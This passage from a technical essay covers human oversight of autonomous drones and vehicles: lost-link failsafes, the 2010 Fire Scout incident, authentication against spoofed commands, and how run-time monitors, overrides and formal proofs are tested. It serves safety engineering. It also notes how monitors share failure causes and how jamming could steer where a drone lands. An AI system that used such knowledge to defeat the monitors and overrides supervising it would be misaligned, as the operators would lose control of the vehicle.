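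A preview is good for catching misunderstandings. If the model has picked the wrong building, the operator can see the mistake on a map at a glance. A preview is much less useful for errors that don't show on the map, such as a route that is safe only if the map's power lines are up to date. The preview also shows operators the model's answer before they have formed their own, and an answer that looks reasonable discourages further checking.

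Merritt and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that strong cues and alerts can improve short-term performance but narrow the operator's attention, so that the operator handles the highlighted drone well and loses track of the others. They recommend measuring what operators understand and whether their trust matches the system's reliability, along with task success. Their paper presents a position and a prototype, but no data on how often operators catch a bad plan.

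*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a smaller role. They help people express what they want and review evidence, but make no consequential decisions. Other learned models propose actions, and a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits before it can run. A person approves consequential actions and can override the system. That person doesn't need to look for violations that a program can detect more reliably, and only has to judge whether an action is wise.

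The system has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. If each aircraft proposed one consequential action every 10 minutes, an operator would have to approve 20 a minute, or one every 3 seconds. If a careful decision takes 15 seconds, one person can make four a minute, enough for 40 aircraft. For one person to oversee all 200, the designers would have to define "consequential" so narrowly that four-fifths of those actions no longer need approval, or let the operator approve them in batches.

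### Does approval under time pressure mean anything?

Long before language models, Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check in real time that it has decided correctly. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task, it is unclear what that judgment adds. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. Where people must check the details, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

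An operator's approval can be useful even without a full check. The survey drone's operator may be unable to verify the geometry of a second pass, but may know that the farmer has asked for no flights over the eastern corner while the cattle are there. Such knowledge is a good reason to ask a person, and the operator can apply it in a few seconds if the display shows the drone's planned route. An operator who has only the information the software supplies, and no time to look for more, adds very little beyond a record of who approved the flight.

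A designer can find out which of these cases applies by testing operators in a simulator. The test team can insert faulty plans among good ones, vary the time allowed for each, and count how many faulty plans the operators reject. Suppose they reject 18 of 20 when they have 30 seconds per plan, but only 6 of 20 when they have five seconds. The safety analysis should then assume that a five-second approval catches no more than 30% of faulty plans. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failure rate were raised artificially, which is a reason to keep such tests out of live operations.

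The result also suggests that the designers could ask for approval earlier, when the drone finishes its last line rather than when its battery is nearly empty. They could let the operator set limits once for routine decisions, and ask for individual approval only for the few that depend on local knowledge. When the drone cannot safely wait for an answer, it has to follow a rule written beforehand.

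## What should a vehicle do when it loses contact with its operator?

A vehicle depends most on its prewritten rules when it loses the link to its operator. Lost links are routine in unmanned flight, and operators usually restore contact soon. Until then, the vehicle has to detect the loss and choose a response on its own.

### Noticing the silence

A vehicle infers that its link is broken when expected messages stop arriving. The control station sends a short periodic signal called a heartbeat, and the vehicle restarts a timer whenever one arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, the vehicle treats the link as lost. *GCS Failsafe*, a page in the manual for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, gives a default limit of five seconds. It lists several causes of a missing heartbeat, including distance, a dead radio, a loose wire and an operator who has switched the control station off.

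The timer responds to all these causes in the same way. When ArduPilot's developers discussed the five-second rule, Mackay (2014) worried in *Copter GCS failsafe* that a drone might try to fly home merely because somebody had disconnected its telemetry, the stream of data between vehicle and station.

A longer timeout causes fewer false alarms but lets the vehicle travel further before it reacts. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, from the drone manufacturer's manual, gives a default of 60 seconds. If the control station loses power, a survey drone flying at 15 metres a second would travel 75 metres before reacting with a five-second timeout, and 900 metres with a 60-second one. Suppose instead that a hill blocks the drone's signal for 40 seconds on each of six survey lines. The five-second timeout would interrupt the work six times for a link that would have recovered anyway,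 while the 60-second timeout would let the drone finish all six lines.

Those 900 metres are less worrying if the drone is following a planned route inside a geofence. A drone steered by hand keeps flying according to the last stick position until the timer runs out, so PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* advises users to keep the timeout for manual control short.

Designers can also make the first response mild, so that a false alarm does little harm. By default, PX4 responds to most failures by hovering or circling for a set time before doing anything more drastic. Betaflight, flight software for small quadcopters, waits 1.5 seconds by default and then stops the motors, so the drone drops. Stopping the motors keeps an uncontrolled drone from flying far, but a brief loss of signal over a road could cause an accident.

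A link may also deliver messages too late or too corrupted to be useful. In *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, counts both problems as interruptions and lets the remote pilot declare the link lost. ICAO sets no universal timeout, because the acceptable delay depends on the airspace. The volume set its standards to apply from 26 November 2026. Related rules on operating these aircraft may come much later. Diotalevi's *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), written for a federation of air traffic controllers, reports a recommendation to postpone them to November 2030.

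### From waiting to landing

Engineers can write lost-link behaviour as a state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. One for the survey drone might look like this:

| State | What the drone does | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Continues along its survey line | 5 seconds pass without a valid signal |
| Trying another link | Hovers and tries the mobile phone network | 15 more seconds pass without a connection |
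| Following a preset route | Climbs to 90 metres and flies to a point in view of the control station | It reaches the point |
| Loitering | Hovers and listens | 3 minutes pass, or the battery has just enough charge for the return |
| Returning | Flies home by a route that avoids the road | It reaches the launch point |
| Landing | Descends and stops its motors | The flight is over |
| Terminating | Cuts power and opens a parachute | The flight is over |

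The drone can enter the terminating state from any other airborne state, but only if it is about to leave its permitted area and nothing milder has worked.

In ICAO's terms, the first two rows cover the "decision state", in which the link has failed but the allowed time has not run out. After 20 seconds, the drone enters the "lost link state". In the hill example, climbing to 90 metres might restore the signal.

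The loitering rule needs a good estimate of the battery's remaining flight time. PX4 can use this estimate to start the return when the remaining time falls to the time needed to get home plus a safety margin. However, this function never triggers if PX4 has no estimate, for example because nobody has entered the battery's capacity, and PX4 gives no warning of the omission. The drone then has only a cruder safeguard, which is based on the battery's percentage of charge and ignores the distance home.

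When several failures occur together, PX4 takes the most severe response that any of them calls for. From least to most severe, the responses are holding position, returning, landing, stopping the motors and terminating the flight. If one failure calls for a return and another for a landing, the drone lands. This makes sense over an empty field, but PX4 uses the same ranking when the drone is above a road.

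### Giving control back

If the signal returns within the first 20 seconds, the survey drone can carry on with its survey. If the signal returns later, the drone may be halfway home, and the operator may have cleared people from the landing area or asked other aircraft to keep away. If the drone then went back to its seventh survey line, it would surprise everyone who expected it to land.

ICAO therefore requires the remote pilot to act before an aircraft can leave the lost-link state and resume normal operation. Similarly, a drone running ArduPilot that has started to return keeps returning after contact resumes, until the pilot selects another mode. This can confuse a pilot whose switch is already set to the desired mode, because the pilot has to move the switch away and back before the drone responds.

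Betaflight accepts a valid message immediately during its initial waiting period, but once the main failsafe has started, the signal must also stay good for a set time before the pilot regains control. This delay prevents the rapid switching back and forth that an unlatched monitor can cause.

### A helicopter heads for Washington

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter with a gross weight of 3,150 pounds (1,430 kilograms), from Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, its operators lost contact with it (FlightGlobal, 2010). Its software should have flown it back to the airfield, but the helicopter flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) north-northwest and entered restricted airspace around Washington.

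A Navy spokesman told CBS News, in *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, that operators had no contact with the helicopter for about 20 minutes. Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) reports that the loss lasted more than half an hour. The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station when the helicopter was about 40 miles from Washington, at about 2,000 feet. They sent it to land at Webster Field, an airfield belonging to the same base.

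The Navy blamed a software fault. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), which drew on reporting by Aviation Week, adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine. The command cancelled the routine, and the helicopter continued on its course.

A state machine can easily contain this kind of gap. In the survey drone's table, a valid message in the first 20 seconds cancels the countdown. This is correct if the link has recovered, but a single message can also get through a link that is about to fail again. The software must therefore restart the timer after every message. Otherwise, if the link fails again, the drone may fly on with nothing to trigger a return. The public accounts of the Fire Scout don't give enough detail to show whether its software had this flaw.

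Engineers can look for such gaps by listing every combination of state and event. The survey drone has seven states and four relevant events: a valid message, an expired timer, a low battery and an approaching boundary. Each of the 28 combinations needs a defined result. The engineers also have to decide which event takes priority when two occur at nearly the same time.

Some of the Fire Scout's other protections worked. Its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to radar, signalled that it had lost communications, and the Navy told the Federal Aviation Administration whose aircraft it was. The operators could also try to reach it through the second control station. But in the previous year's report, *VTUAV (Fire Scout)*, the Pentagon's test office had called the helicopter's main command link "not reliable". The Navy resumed flights on 10 October with new software and operating procedures,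 FlightGlobal reported.

The Navy and a Pentagon tester later disagreed about how to count dropouts. According to Breaking Defense (2011), Rear Admiral William Shannon rejected the idea that a five-minute loss of link made a five-hour mission incomplete. That is a reasonable way to judge the mission's usefulness, since five minutes is less than 2% of five hours, but a poor way to judge safety. At the average speed the reports imply for 2 August, a helicopter that failed to follow its lost-link routine would travel roughly 4 to 6 miles in five minutes.

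### Why stopping is not always safe

Returning to base was the right plan for a helicopter near its airfield, but other vehicles need other safe states.

| Vehicle | Common response | When the response is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | Stop | On a level crossing, in a tunnel or in the path of a fire engine |
| Multirotor drone | Hover, then return or land | Over a road or crowd, or with an obstacle on the way home |
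| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circle, then fly to a landing site | With little fuel, or without a reliable position |
| Submersible | Hold depth or surface | Under ice, or beneath a passing ship |
| Spacecraft | Stay in or move to an orbit clear of other objects | When reaching that orbit requires a manoeuvre close to another satellite |

A ground vehicle has the simplest option because it can stop without falling, sinking or drifting. It may still have to move if it stops in a dangerous place. But driving to the roadside can be worse than staying still if somebody is under it, as happened after a collision involving a Cruise robotaxi in 2023.

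If a fixed-wing aircraft loses its position estimate as well as its link, and cannot return or land normally, PX4 makes it circle at a constant bank angle for a set time and then descend. The aircraft cannot correct for wind during this manoeuvre, so a wind of 10 metres a second moves its circle 600 metres in a minute, which may take it from open fields to an area with houses.

For submersibles, the options in ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* include sending a warning, stopping the motors, holding depth and surfacing. Holding depth avoids ships but uses power, while a vehicle with its motors stopped rises or sinks according to its buoyancy. If a cable connects the vehicle to its operator, five seconds without contact is a useful sign of a problem. A submersible without a cable may be out of contact for most of its mission, so its designers need a timer based on the next scheduled contact.

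The inspection satellites in the STARS programme could coast on an elliptical path around their target. A satellite that loses contact before reaching such a path must either drift or fire its thrusters without supervision. Turning its solar panels towards the Sun would protect its power supply, but might point its antenna away from the ground station.

Aircraft also have to behave in a way that air traffic controllers can predict. In a contribution to ITU's *Report of the Director on the Activities of the Radiocommunication Sector* (2023), ICAO explains that the operator loads a lost-link flight profile before take-off and can update it only while the link works. If the link fails, the aircraft follows that profile and, where the airspace requires a transponder, sends code 7400 to signal the lost link.

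An aircraft that has lost its link can't be fully predictable, because its automatic collision avoidance system remains active. Diotalevi points out that the aircraft may turn away if a military pilot approaches to intercept it. Interception rules rely heavily on visual signals between the two aircraft, and an unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to see them.

### A boundary outside the autopilot

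PX4's ordinary geofence triggers only after the vehicle has crossed the boundary. The development version adds an inner boundary, so a drone can hold there and terminate its flight only if it reaches the outer one. The gap between the two should be at least the drone's stopping distance. Both boundaries, like every response in the state machine, still fail if the autopilot that runs them has failed.

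*Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, by Ancel, Young and colleagues, describes NASA's Safeguard, a geofence on separate hardware. Five times a second, Safeguard predicts where the drone would hit the ground if it lost all power at that moment. If the predicted path crosses the boundary, Safeguard can issue an ordinary warning, whose timing the user can adjust, or a critical warning. The critical warning comes early enough that ending the flight then would still keep the drone inside the boundary.

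This calculation can require a wider margin than braking does. Suppose the survey drone is flying towards the road at 15 metres a second, 60 metres above the ground. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in about 28 metres. If it loses power, it falls for 3.5 seconds and travels about 52 metres forward, ignoring air resistance. Safeguard would therefore have to act while the drone still had plenty of room to stop normally.

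Flight termination is the final layer. In PX4, it switches off the controllers and sets each motor and other output to a preset value, which can open a parachute or help a fixed-wing aircraft glide. A parachute softens the impact but may carry the drone further. A drone descending from 60 metres at 5 metres a second drifts 96 metres in a wind of 8 metres a second. The designer has to allow for that distance when setting the boundary, or the drone may land somewhere dangerous, such as a motorway.

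Flight termination destroys or damages the vehicle even when a false alarm triggers it, which is a good reason for PX4 to leave it off by default for geofence breaches. A designer who turns it on should give it a separate power supply and, as with the operator's stop command, its own pathway.

If an unmanned aircraft's last onboard safeguard is missing or fails, someone may have to bring the aircraft down from outside. The Register describes an MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan that failed to follow its safety procedures after operators lost control. A crewed US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border. A shootdown like this requires a fighter nearby and an area where the wreckage can fall safely.

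### NASA's tests of automatic contingencies

NASA combined Safeguard with monitors for the battery, the pilot's radio link, satellite navigation, nearby obstacles and the danger to people below. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, reports on 115 flights with a small drone. During 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the software recorded what it would have done but could not command the autopilot. In 54 later flights, it could change the autopilot's mode.

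The software had three main responses. If navigation failed or the battery ran low, it triggered an immediate landing. If the drone lost the pilot's radio link, the software sent it to an assigned landing site. If the drone came within 50 feet (15 metres) of an obstacle, the software made it hover so that the pilot could take over. When several problems occurred together, landing immediately took priority over flying to the assigned site, and both took priority over hovering.

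On flight 97, the drone followed a triangular route among virtual buildings and crowds. The software made it hover twice near buildings. Later, when the drone approached a crowd, the software sent it towards the assigned landing site. The software also ordered an immediate landing in a narrow gap between two buildings with many virtual people below. In the last two cases the software also recommended a hover, but it correctly chose the higher-priority response. After each intervention the pilot took control, moved the drone past the hazard and resumed the route.

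Flight 115 had a real communications problem when the telemetry signal to the ground station became weak. The commercial autopilot reacted before NASA's software did and started flying towards the nearest safe landing place. Using a separate radio link that still worked, the pilot disconnected NASA's software, ordered a hover and waited about a minute for the telemetry signal to recover. The pilot then put the drone back on its route and reconnected the software.

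A vehicle should be able to detect which link it has lost. In NASA's earlier design, for example, a drone that lost contact with its planning station would hover, because the pilot could still reach it by radio. If it lost radio contact with the pilot, it would go to a landing site, because there might be no one who could end a hover.

The pilot could also use a radio-controlled relay to cut NASA's software off from the autopilot, and the software could not resume the planned route until the pilot gave permission with the throttle. On a delivery drone far from its pilot, both safeguards would stop working if the radio link failed.

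Ancel and colleagues report that the autopilot responded almost immediately and as expected in nearly all cases, but they don't give a failure rate. The test range had no real buildings or crowds, and the team didn't create real failures by damaging the motors or autopilot. The tests also covered only the change of mode, not how well the autopilot flew afterwards. This gap matters because, under the software's order of priority, a drone that lost its radio link beside a building would be sent to the landing site even if the building stood in the way. It would need some other protection to get around the building. The software sent its commands through the commercial autopilot, so it offered little protection if the autopilot could no longer fly the drone. The researchers acknowledge that a full version would need an independent controller.

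### Refusing commands from a stranger

A vehicle that has lost contact with its operator also has to verify the source of any messages it receives. ICAO requires the link to let an aircraft confirm at any time that an authorised station is controlling it.

In one common method, the station and the vehicle are given the same secret key before launch. The station uses the key to calculate a short code from each command and a running number, then sends all three. The vehicle repeats the calculation. If its code differs, somebody without the key has written or changed the message, and the vehicle discards it. The running number prevents replay, in which an attacker records a genuine order to land and sends it again later. The vehicle has already accepted that number, so it ignores the copy.

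Heartbeats need the same protection. Otherwise an attacker could block the operator's signal and send false heartbeats, and the vehicle would never detect that it had lost contact with its operator.

When a message fails the check, the vehicle should usually discard it, record it, alert the operator and continue for as long as valid heartbeats arrive. A flood of bad messages then matters only if it keeps valid ones from getting through. Stopping the vehicle after any failed check would let anyone with a cheap transmitter disable it by sending nonsense, without knowing the key.

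An attacker can cause a lost link by jamming, which means drowning out the operator's signal with radio noise. The vehicle's response may then be what the attacker wants. If a delivery drone lands after five seconds without a signal, for example, a thief can choose where it lands by choosing where to jam it. A route that takes the drone away from the point where it lost contact is harder to exploit, although the attacker may jam its satellite navigation as well. Air traffic controllers need to know lost-link procedures in advance, but the same knowledge would help an attacker.

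Strict authentication can also block operators trying to recover a vehicle. If the vehicle accepts commands from only one ground station and that station loses power, it will reject commands from any other. The Fire Scout's operators recovered it through another ground station. ICAO's draft operating rules in the 2023 report allow such emergency handovers, but require the new station to prove that it is authorised. The vehicle therefore needs to be set up to recognise a backup station before the main one fails.

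### Human control during a long silence

While the link is down, people control the vehicle only through decisions they made earlier, such as the route, the geofence, the lost-link plan and any structured mission order. The faster the surroundings change, the sooner those decisions become outdated.

After a submersible has mapped an empty stretch of seabed for ten hours, its operator would probably still give it the same orders. But a drone above a town may need different orders after a minute, because people have filled a street that was empty.

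Operators can reduce the problem by updating the lost-link plan while they still have contact. Suppose a pilot sees a storm forming over the landing site five hours into a flight and changes the plan to use another site. If the link fails ten minutes later, the aircraft acts on a decision that is ten minutes old instead of five hours old. Designers could have the system prompt the pilot to review the plan regularly, especially before the aircraft enters an area with poor reception.

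The designer can also restrict what the vehicle may do the longer it is out of contact. ArduPilot has an option that lets a drone continue its mission after losing contact with the ground station. That is reasonable for two minutes over a farmer's field, but less so for an hour. The survey drone might be allowed to finish its current line, then only to look for a signal, and after three minutes only to go home and land. An armed vehicle should lose permission to fire well before it loses permission to return.

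Under these conditions, instructions fixed before launch are a real but limited form of human control, because a person has decided what the vehicle may do and how long each permission lasts. They are a poor substitute for an operator when the vehicle must make a new judgment that could harm someone, as in the pirate scenario. The vehicle should have a harmless response available in that situation. If it has none, its operator should not send it where a long loss of contact is likely.

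Before the flight, people had written suitable instructions for the Fire Scout to return to its airfield. It still flew the wrong way for at least 20 minutes, and nobody could correct it until another station restored the link. Such instructions give people control during a loss of contact only if the vehicle follows them, so engineers need good evidence before launch that it will.

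## How can designers show that the limits and the override work?

The most obvious evidence is a long record of operation without an accident. Such a record is good for exposing common faults, but the strictest safety targets concern very rare ones. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, explains that European rules for passenger-carrying air taxis require failures that lead to a fatal accident to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

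### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a vehicle fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. If testers see no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate they cannot rule out is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 vehicles running day and night |
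|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

A survey company whose drones fly over empty fields could meet the figure in the first row, but no one could meet the figure in the last. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 (Ladkin, 2015, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*).

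Even these figures are optimistic, because the calculation assumes that testers notice every failure and that the test conditions match future use exactly. Ladkin gives the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred during the test but sometimes occurs in the new application, the software will fail there despite its perfect record. Similarly, 30,000 hours of flight over fields are weak evidence of reliability over a town.

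Fixing faults as they appear takes too long to make software extremely reliable. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. By extending this trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running time.

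Bishop, a software researcher at City University, London, argues that designers can still justify a stronger safety claim than testing alone supports, because something outside the software may prevent a failure from becoming an accident, and because engineers correct faults that show up in service. Both reasons apply to the survey company, whose drone may fail over an empty field and be repaired before its next flight. The prospect of repair is less reassuring if the first failure kills somebody.

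### Proving the small parts instead

Run-time assurance offers another argument, because only the monitor, backup controller and switch need thorough verification.

Suppose the complex controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the protective parts fail to deal with one dangerous command in a million. If the two kinds of failure are independent, an accident happens once in a billion hours. Testers could support the first figure with 3,000 failure-free hours and the second with three million simulated dangerous commands, if the simulation is realistic.

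But suppose one dangerous command in 100 comes from a false position that also misleads the monitor. Accidents then happen once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times as often. The argument depends on the parts failing independently, and testing can't establish that either. Butler and Finelli consider two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together once in 10 billion hours. But even if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure.

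Engineers often try to gain independence by having different teams write different software, but this defence is weaker than it looks. Grosvenor and colleagues note that in nuclear plants, the main concern about common causes is a fault that exists in every identical copy of a program, and that different designs are the established defence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. Two independent versions with that rate would fail together about once in two million inputs, but the researchers found far more joint failures than they would expect from independent versions. People who solve the same problem tend to find the same parts of it difficult, so their programs can fail on the same inputs.

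A monitor has a different job from the controller it supervises, so its programmers are less likely to repeat the same mistake. The two may still share a sensor, a clock, a map or a power supply. Engineers can list everything the two share, make each item fail on purpose, and check whether both go wrong. The deliberate failures matter because the list may be incomplete. Ladkin describes developers who had tried to avoid depending on satellite navigation and assured the assessors that their software didn't. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

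Some designs deliberately give up the safety layer's independence. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the safety layer of an automated vehicle receives data from the learned layer, such as lane positions that help determine whether an obstacle is in the vehicle's path. Engineers can therefore no longer assume that the safety layer is free of faults, and the original guarantee holds only if the design meets a further independence condition.

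Small parts can also contain simple mistakes. Torens and colleagues wrote monitoring rules in a formal language and compiled them into code with notes that let a reviewer trace each line to its requirement. One requirement limits the error in a measured direction to 0.8 degrees for aircraft more than 14 nautical miles away. In their printed example, the formal rule is true when the error exceeds 0.8 degrees, and the alarm sounds when the rule is false, so the monitor as written would reject good data and accept bad data. The listing is an illustration, not flight software, but even a perfect compiler would have reproduced the mistake, so someone still has to check the rule against its purpose.

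### Analysing a neural network's wingman

Accidents can also happen when every part works as intended but the parts interact badly. Analysts use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem, to find such cases. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what commands each part and what information comes back. For each command, they ask whether it could cause a hazard if it were sent, not sent, sent too early or too late, stopped too soon, or continued too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could arise and write requirements to prevent it.

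*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. The wingman stands in for an unmanned aircraft but carries a safety pilot, who can take control, and an engineer, who starts and ends each test.

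The network sends its commands to a run-time filter, which changes any that would cause a collision or take the aircraft across a geofence. The filtered commands go to a control selector, which also receives commands from the safety pilot and passes one set to the aircraft. A separate envelope monitor checks quantities such as speed and the angle of the wings to the airflow. It switches the selector to the pilot's commands when the aircraft exceeds a limit or the pilot asks for control.

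The pilot's request therefore passes through the envelope monitor, which leads to this chain:

| Step in the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Hazards | The aircraft comes too close to another, loses control, leaves its airspace or manoeuvres too violently |
| Unsafe control action | The monitor does not send the switch command although the pilot has asked for control |
| Possible cause | The monitor has a fault |
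| Requirement | The pilot learns of any monitor fault, and the monitor's switch defaults to pilot control |

The default is sensible, but it works only if the faulty monitor can still produce the right output. A monitor stuck on "network in control" would keep blocking the pilot. A direct connection from the pilot's switch to the selector would remove this dependence. The US defence guide similarly recommends a separate pathway for a stop command.

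Through the analysis, the team found that its diagram lacked several signals. The pilot and engineer needed to know, for example, which commands the selector was using and whether it had stopped receiving any. The team also found that the engineer might have to enter a new geofence during a flight. If the aircraft were already too close to the new boundary, no filter could keep it inside. After some debate, the team decided that the interface should check the new boundary and warn the crew before passing the boundary to the filter. A similar problem arises if somebody switches the filter off and then on again when the aircraft has already broken a limit.

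The filter does not account for the turbulent air behind the leader, so the safety pilot has to watch for it and must be told that the filter won't help.

The diagram also shows that the network, the filter, the envelope monitor and the crew's displays all depend on one feed of position and motion data, so an error in that feed may make all of them wrong at once. The crew can look out of the window for an independent check. A truly unmanned wingman has nobody aboard to do so, or to take control under a "default to the pilot" rule, so its designers would need a second source of position data and an automatic safe response.

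STPA produces requirements rather than probabilities, and its results depend on the diagram and the analysts. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe their requirements as early work. They do not specify how often the filter may miss a danger or intervene needlessly, or how much margin it needs between its limits and the envelope monitor's.

### Proving properties of a pilot and a software copilot

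Formal verification can check some of these requirements in every situation that a mathematical model allows. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) used it on a pilot and a software copilot in a simulated air taxi. In one scenario, tall buildings disturb satellite navigation. The copilot compares three position sources, warns the pilot about the unreliable one and recommends another. The pilot can agree or disagree, and makes the final decision. In the other scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad and the pair must choose another site.

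The researchers modelled the pilot and the copilot as components with contracts, which state what each will do given certain inputs. They proved nine properties of the team from those contracts. For instance, if the pilot disagrees with a warning, the aircraft keeps using the same sensor. An unreliable sensor can remain in use only if the pilot disagreed, the sensor became unreliable at the current step, or no reliable sensor was available at the previous step.

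The proof depends on the pilot answering every sensor warning promptly. One of the nine proved properties, that the pilot responds to warnings, only restates a guarantee in the pilot's contract. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing answers to future work. Under their rules, the copilot changes sensors only after the pilot agrees. If a busy pilot takes 20 seconds to answer, an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second travels a kilometre on the bad sensor.

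The model also counts a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is close enough to the one reported by at least one other sensor, so two sensors with the same error would both pass.

To check that the actual copilot met its contract, the researchers translated its rules into the language of a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of steps. They ran 24 queries for the sensor scenario and 26 for the landing scenario. Across the project, they found nine errors: five in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the pilot's expected behaviour.

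The team proof relied on the copilot's contract, which included a check that the new sensor was reliable before a switch. The actual copilot made no such check, so the proof did not apply to it. In another case, a wrongly declared variable made the model checker confirm properties that should have failed. Engineers can guard against this by including some properties they know to be false. If the model checker confirms those too, the model contains an error.

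For the survey drone, a useful extension would be to model an operator who may agree, disagree or not respond. Designers could then try to prove that the drone stays inside its limits in all three cases, and however late any answer comes. The proof would rely less on assuming an ideal operator, although it would still depend on the model of the drone.

### From simulation to orbit

Designers eventually have to check a proof about a model against real hardware. The spacecraft framework that Hobbs and colleagues published in October 2026 adds real equipment one stage at a time. They describe a "trust gap" in which operators don't trust a new system enough to test it extensively, but can't come to trust it without those tests.

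| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Only the control software | Poor decisions and rare combinations of conditions |
| Detailed simulation | Only the control software | Effects of actuator limits and other subsystems |
| Processor in the loop | The flight computer | Timing, data formats and computing load |
| Hardware in the loop | Control board, sensors or actuators as well | Differences between real and simulated equipment |
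| Robotic emulation | Robots or drones that imitate the spacecraft's motion | Effects of real noise and camera errors |
| Flight | The whole spacecraft in orbit | Effects that every earlier stage missed |

Tests with human operators can run alongside these stages and should start early, while the interface is still easy to change.

Tests at every stage must be closed-loop, meaning that each decision changes what the controller encounters next. Playing recorded sensor data into the flight computer shows that the software runs, but not whether a slightly bad turn leads to a worse one, because the turn doesn't change the recording.

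The team took most of these steps to test the neural network that pointed a small satellite's sensor while avoiding the Sun. The team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with more of the hardware, but skipped robotic emulation because the network did not process images or other raw sensor data. The processor tests exposed an error in how the pointing commands were calculated and showed that commands came too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres.

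In orbit, the satellite's orientation usually stayed within 5 degrees of the simulations, with the largest differences after big turns. The team ran these comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position, so they show that the simulators were accurate but not that anyone predicted the flight.

The framework calls for qualification criteria between stages but gives no numerical thresholds, so each team has to set its own, preferably before it sees the results. The survey drone's team might allow processor tests only after 10,000 varied simulations without an unexplained boundary violation, and flight only after it has resolved every fault from the hardware tests and repeated the affected runs. Small numbers of hardware tests are useful for exposing integration faults, but they can't support a reliability claim. Even if all eight tests had succeeded, the true failure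 rate could still have been as high as 31% per run, at 95% confidence.

The satellite team had not yet injected faults, such as a broken sensor, during its hardware tests. Testers need to inject faults because tests on working equipment alone don't show whether a safety monitor works when something fails.

### Testing the override itself

An override needs its own tests because it may go unused for years and then have to work immediately. Testers should measure the whole response, from the operator's action to the change at the motors, because the screen can display "stopping" while the motors keep running. They should repeat the tests with the mission software frozen, then crashed, then repeatedly issuing the opposite command.

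For the survey drone, the tests could include the following, with a simulator for the dangerous ones:

| Condition | What the testers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed command | Delay the stop command by up to 5 seconds, and deliver some commands twice or out of order | The drone stops within the distance the designers calculated for that delay, and no old command restarts it |
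| Failed display | Freeze the video, or show "automatic" when the drone is waiting for manual input | The operator detects the fault and the drone stays in its permitted area |
| Conflicting inputs | Press stop while the mission software orders a new line and the geofence orders a turn | The drone follows the written order of priority every time |
| Handover | Cut the link at each step of a transfer between operators | One operator or the lost-link routine has control at every moment |
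| Unprepared operator | After 40 quiet minutes, make a helicopter appear without warning | The operator chooses the right action in time |

The delay test shows where an override can and cannot work. When the survey drone is 45 metres from the road and flying towards it at 15 metres a second, it must start braking within about 1.1 seconds to avoid crossing. If the link delay alone is 2 seconds, the operator cannot prevent the crossing, so the safety case has to rely on the onboard geofence.

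Delays can also cause software to repeat commands. In the air taxi study, the software copilot did this because its first command had not yet taken effect. The researchers fixed the fault by storing each command until it took effect.

Displays need testing because a wrong status can leave nobody in control. In the wingman analysis, a pilot who does not learn that the selector has switched to manual may keep waiting for the network to fly. Testers should also look for the opposite mistakes, where an operator takes over needlessly or believes they have control when they do not.

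An unprepared operator is the hardest condition to reproduce in a test. The X-62's test pilot knew which limits the software would enforce. Volunteers who know they are testing an emergency stop will watch for an emergency, and each person can be surprised only once, so testers need many people, including some with little recent practice. If 30 operators all respond correctly, the failure rate among similar operators could still be nearly 10%. A designer who needs a lower rate must add protection that does not depend on the operator.

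### What to retest after the software learns

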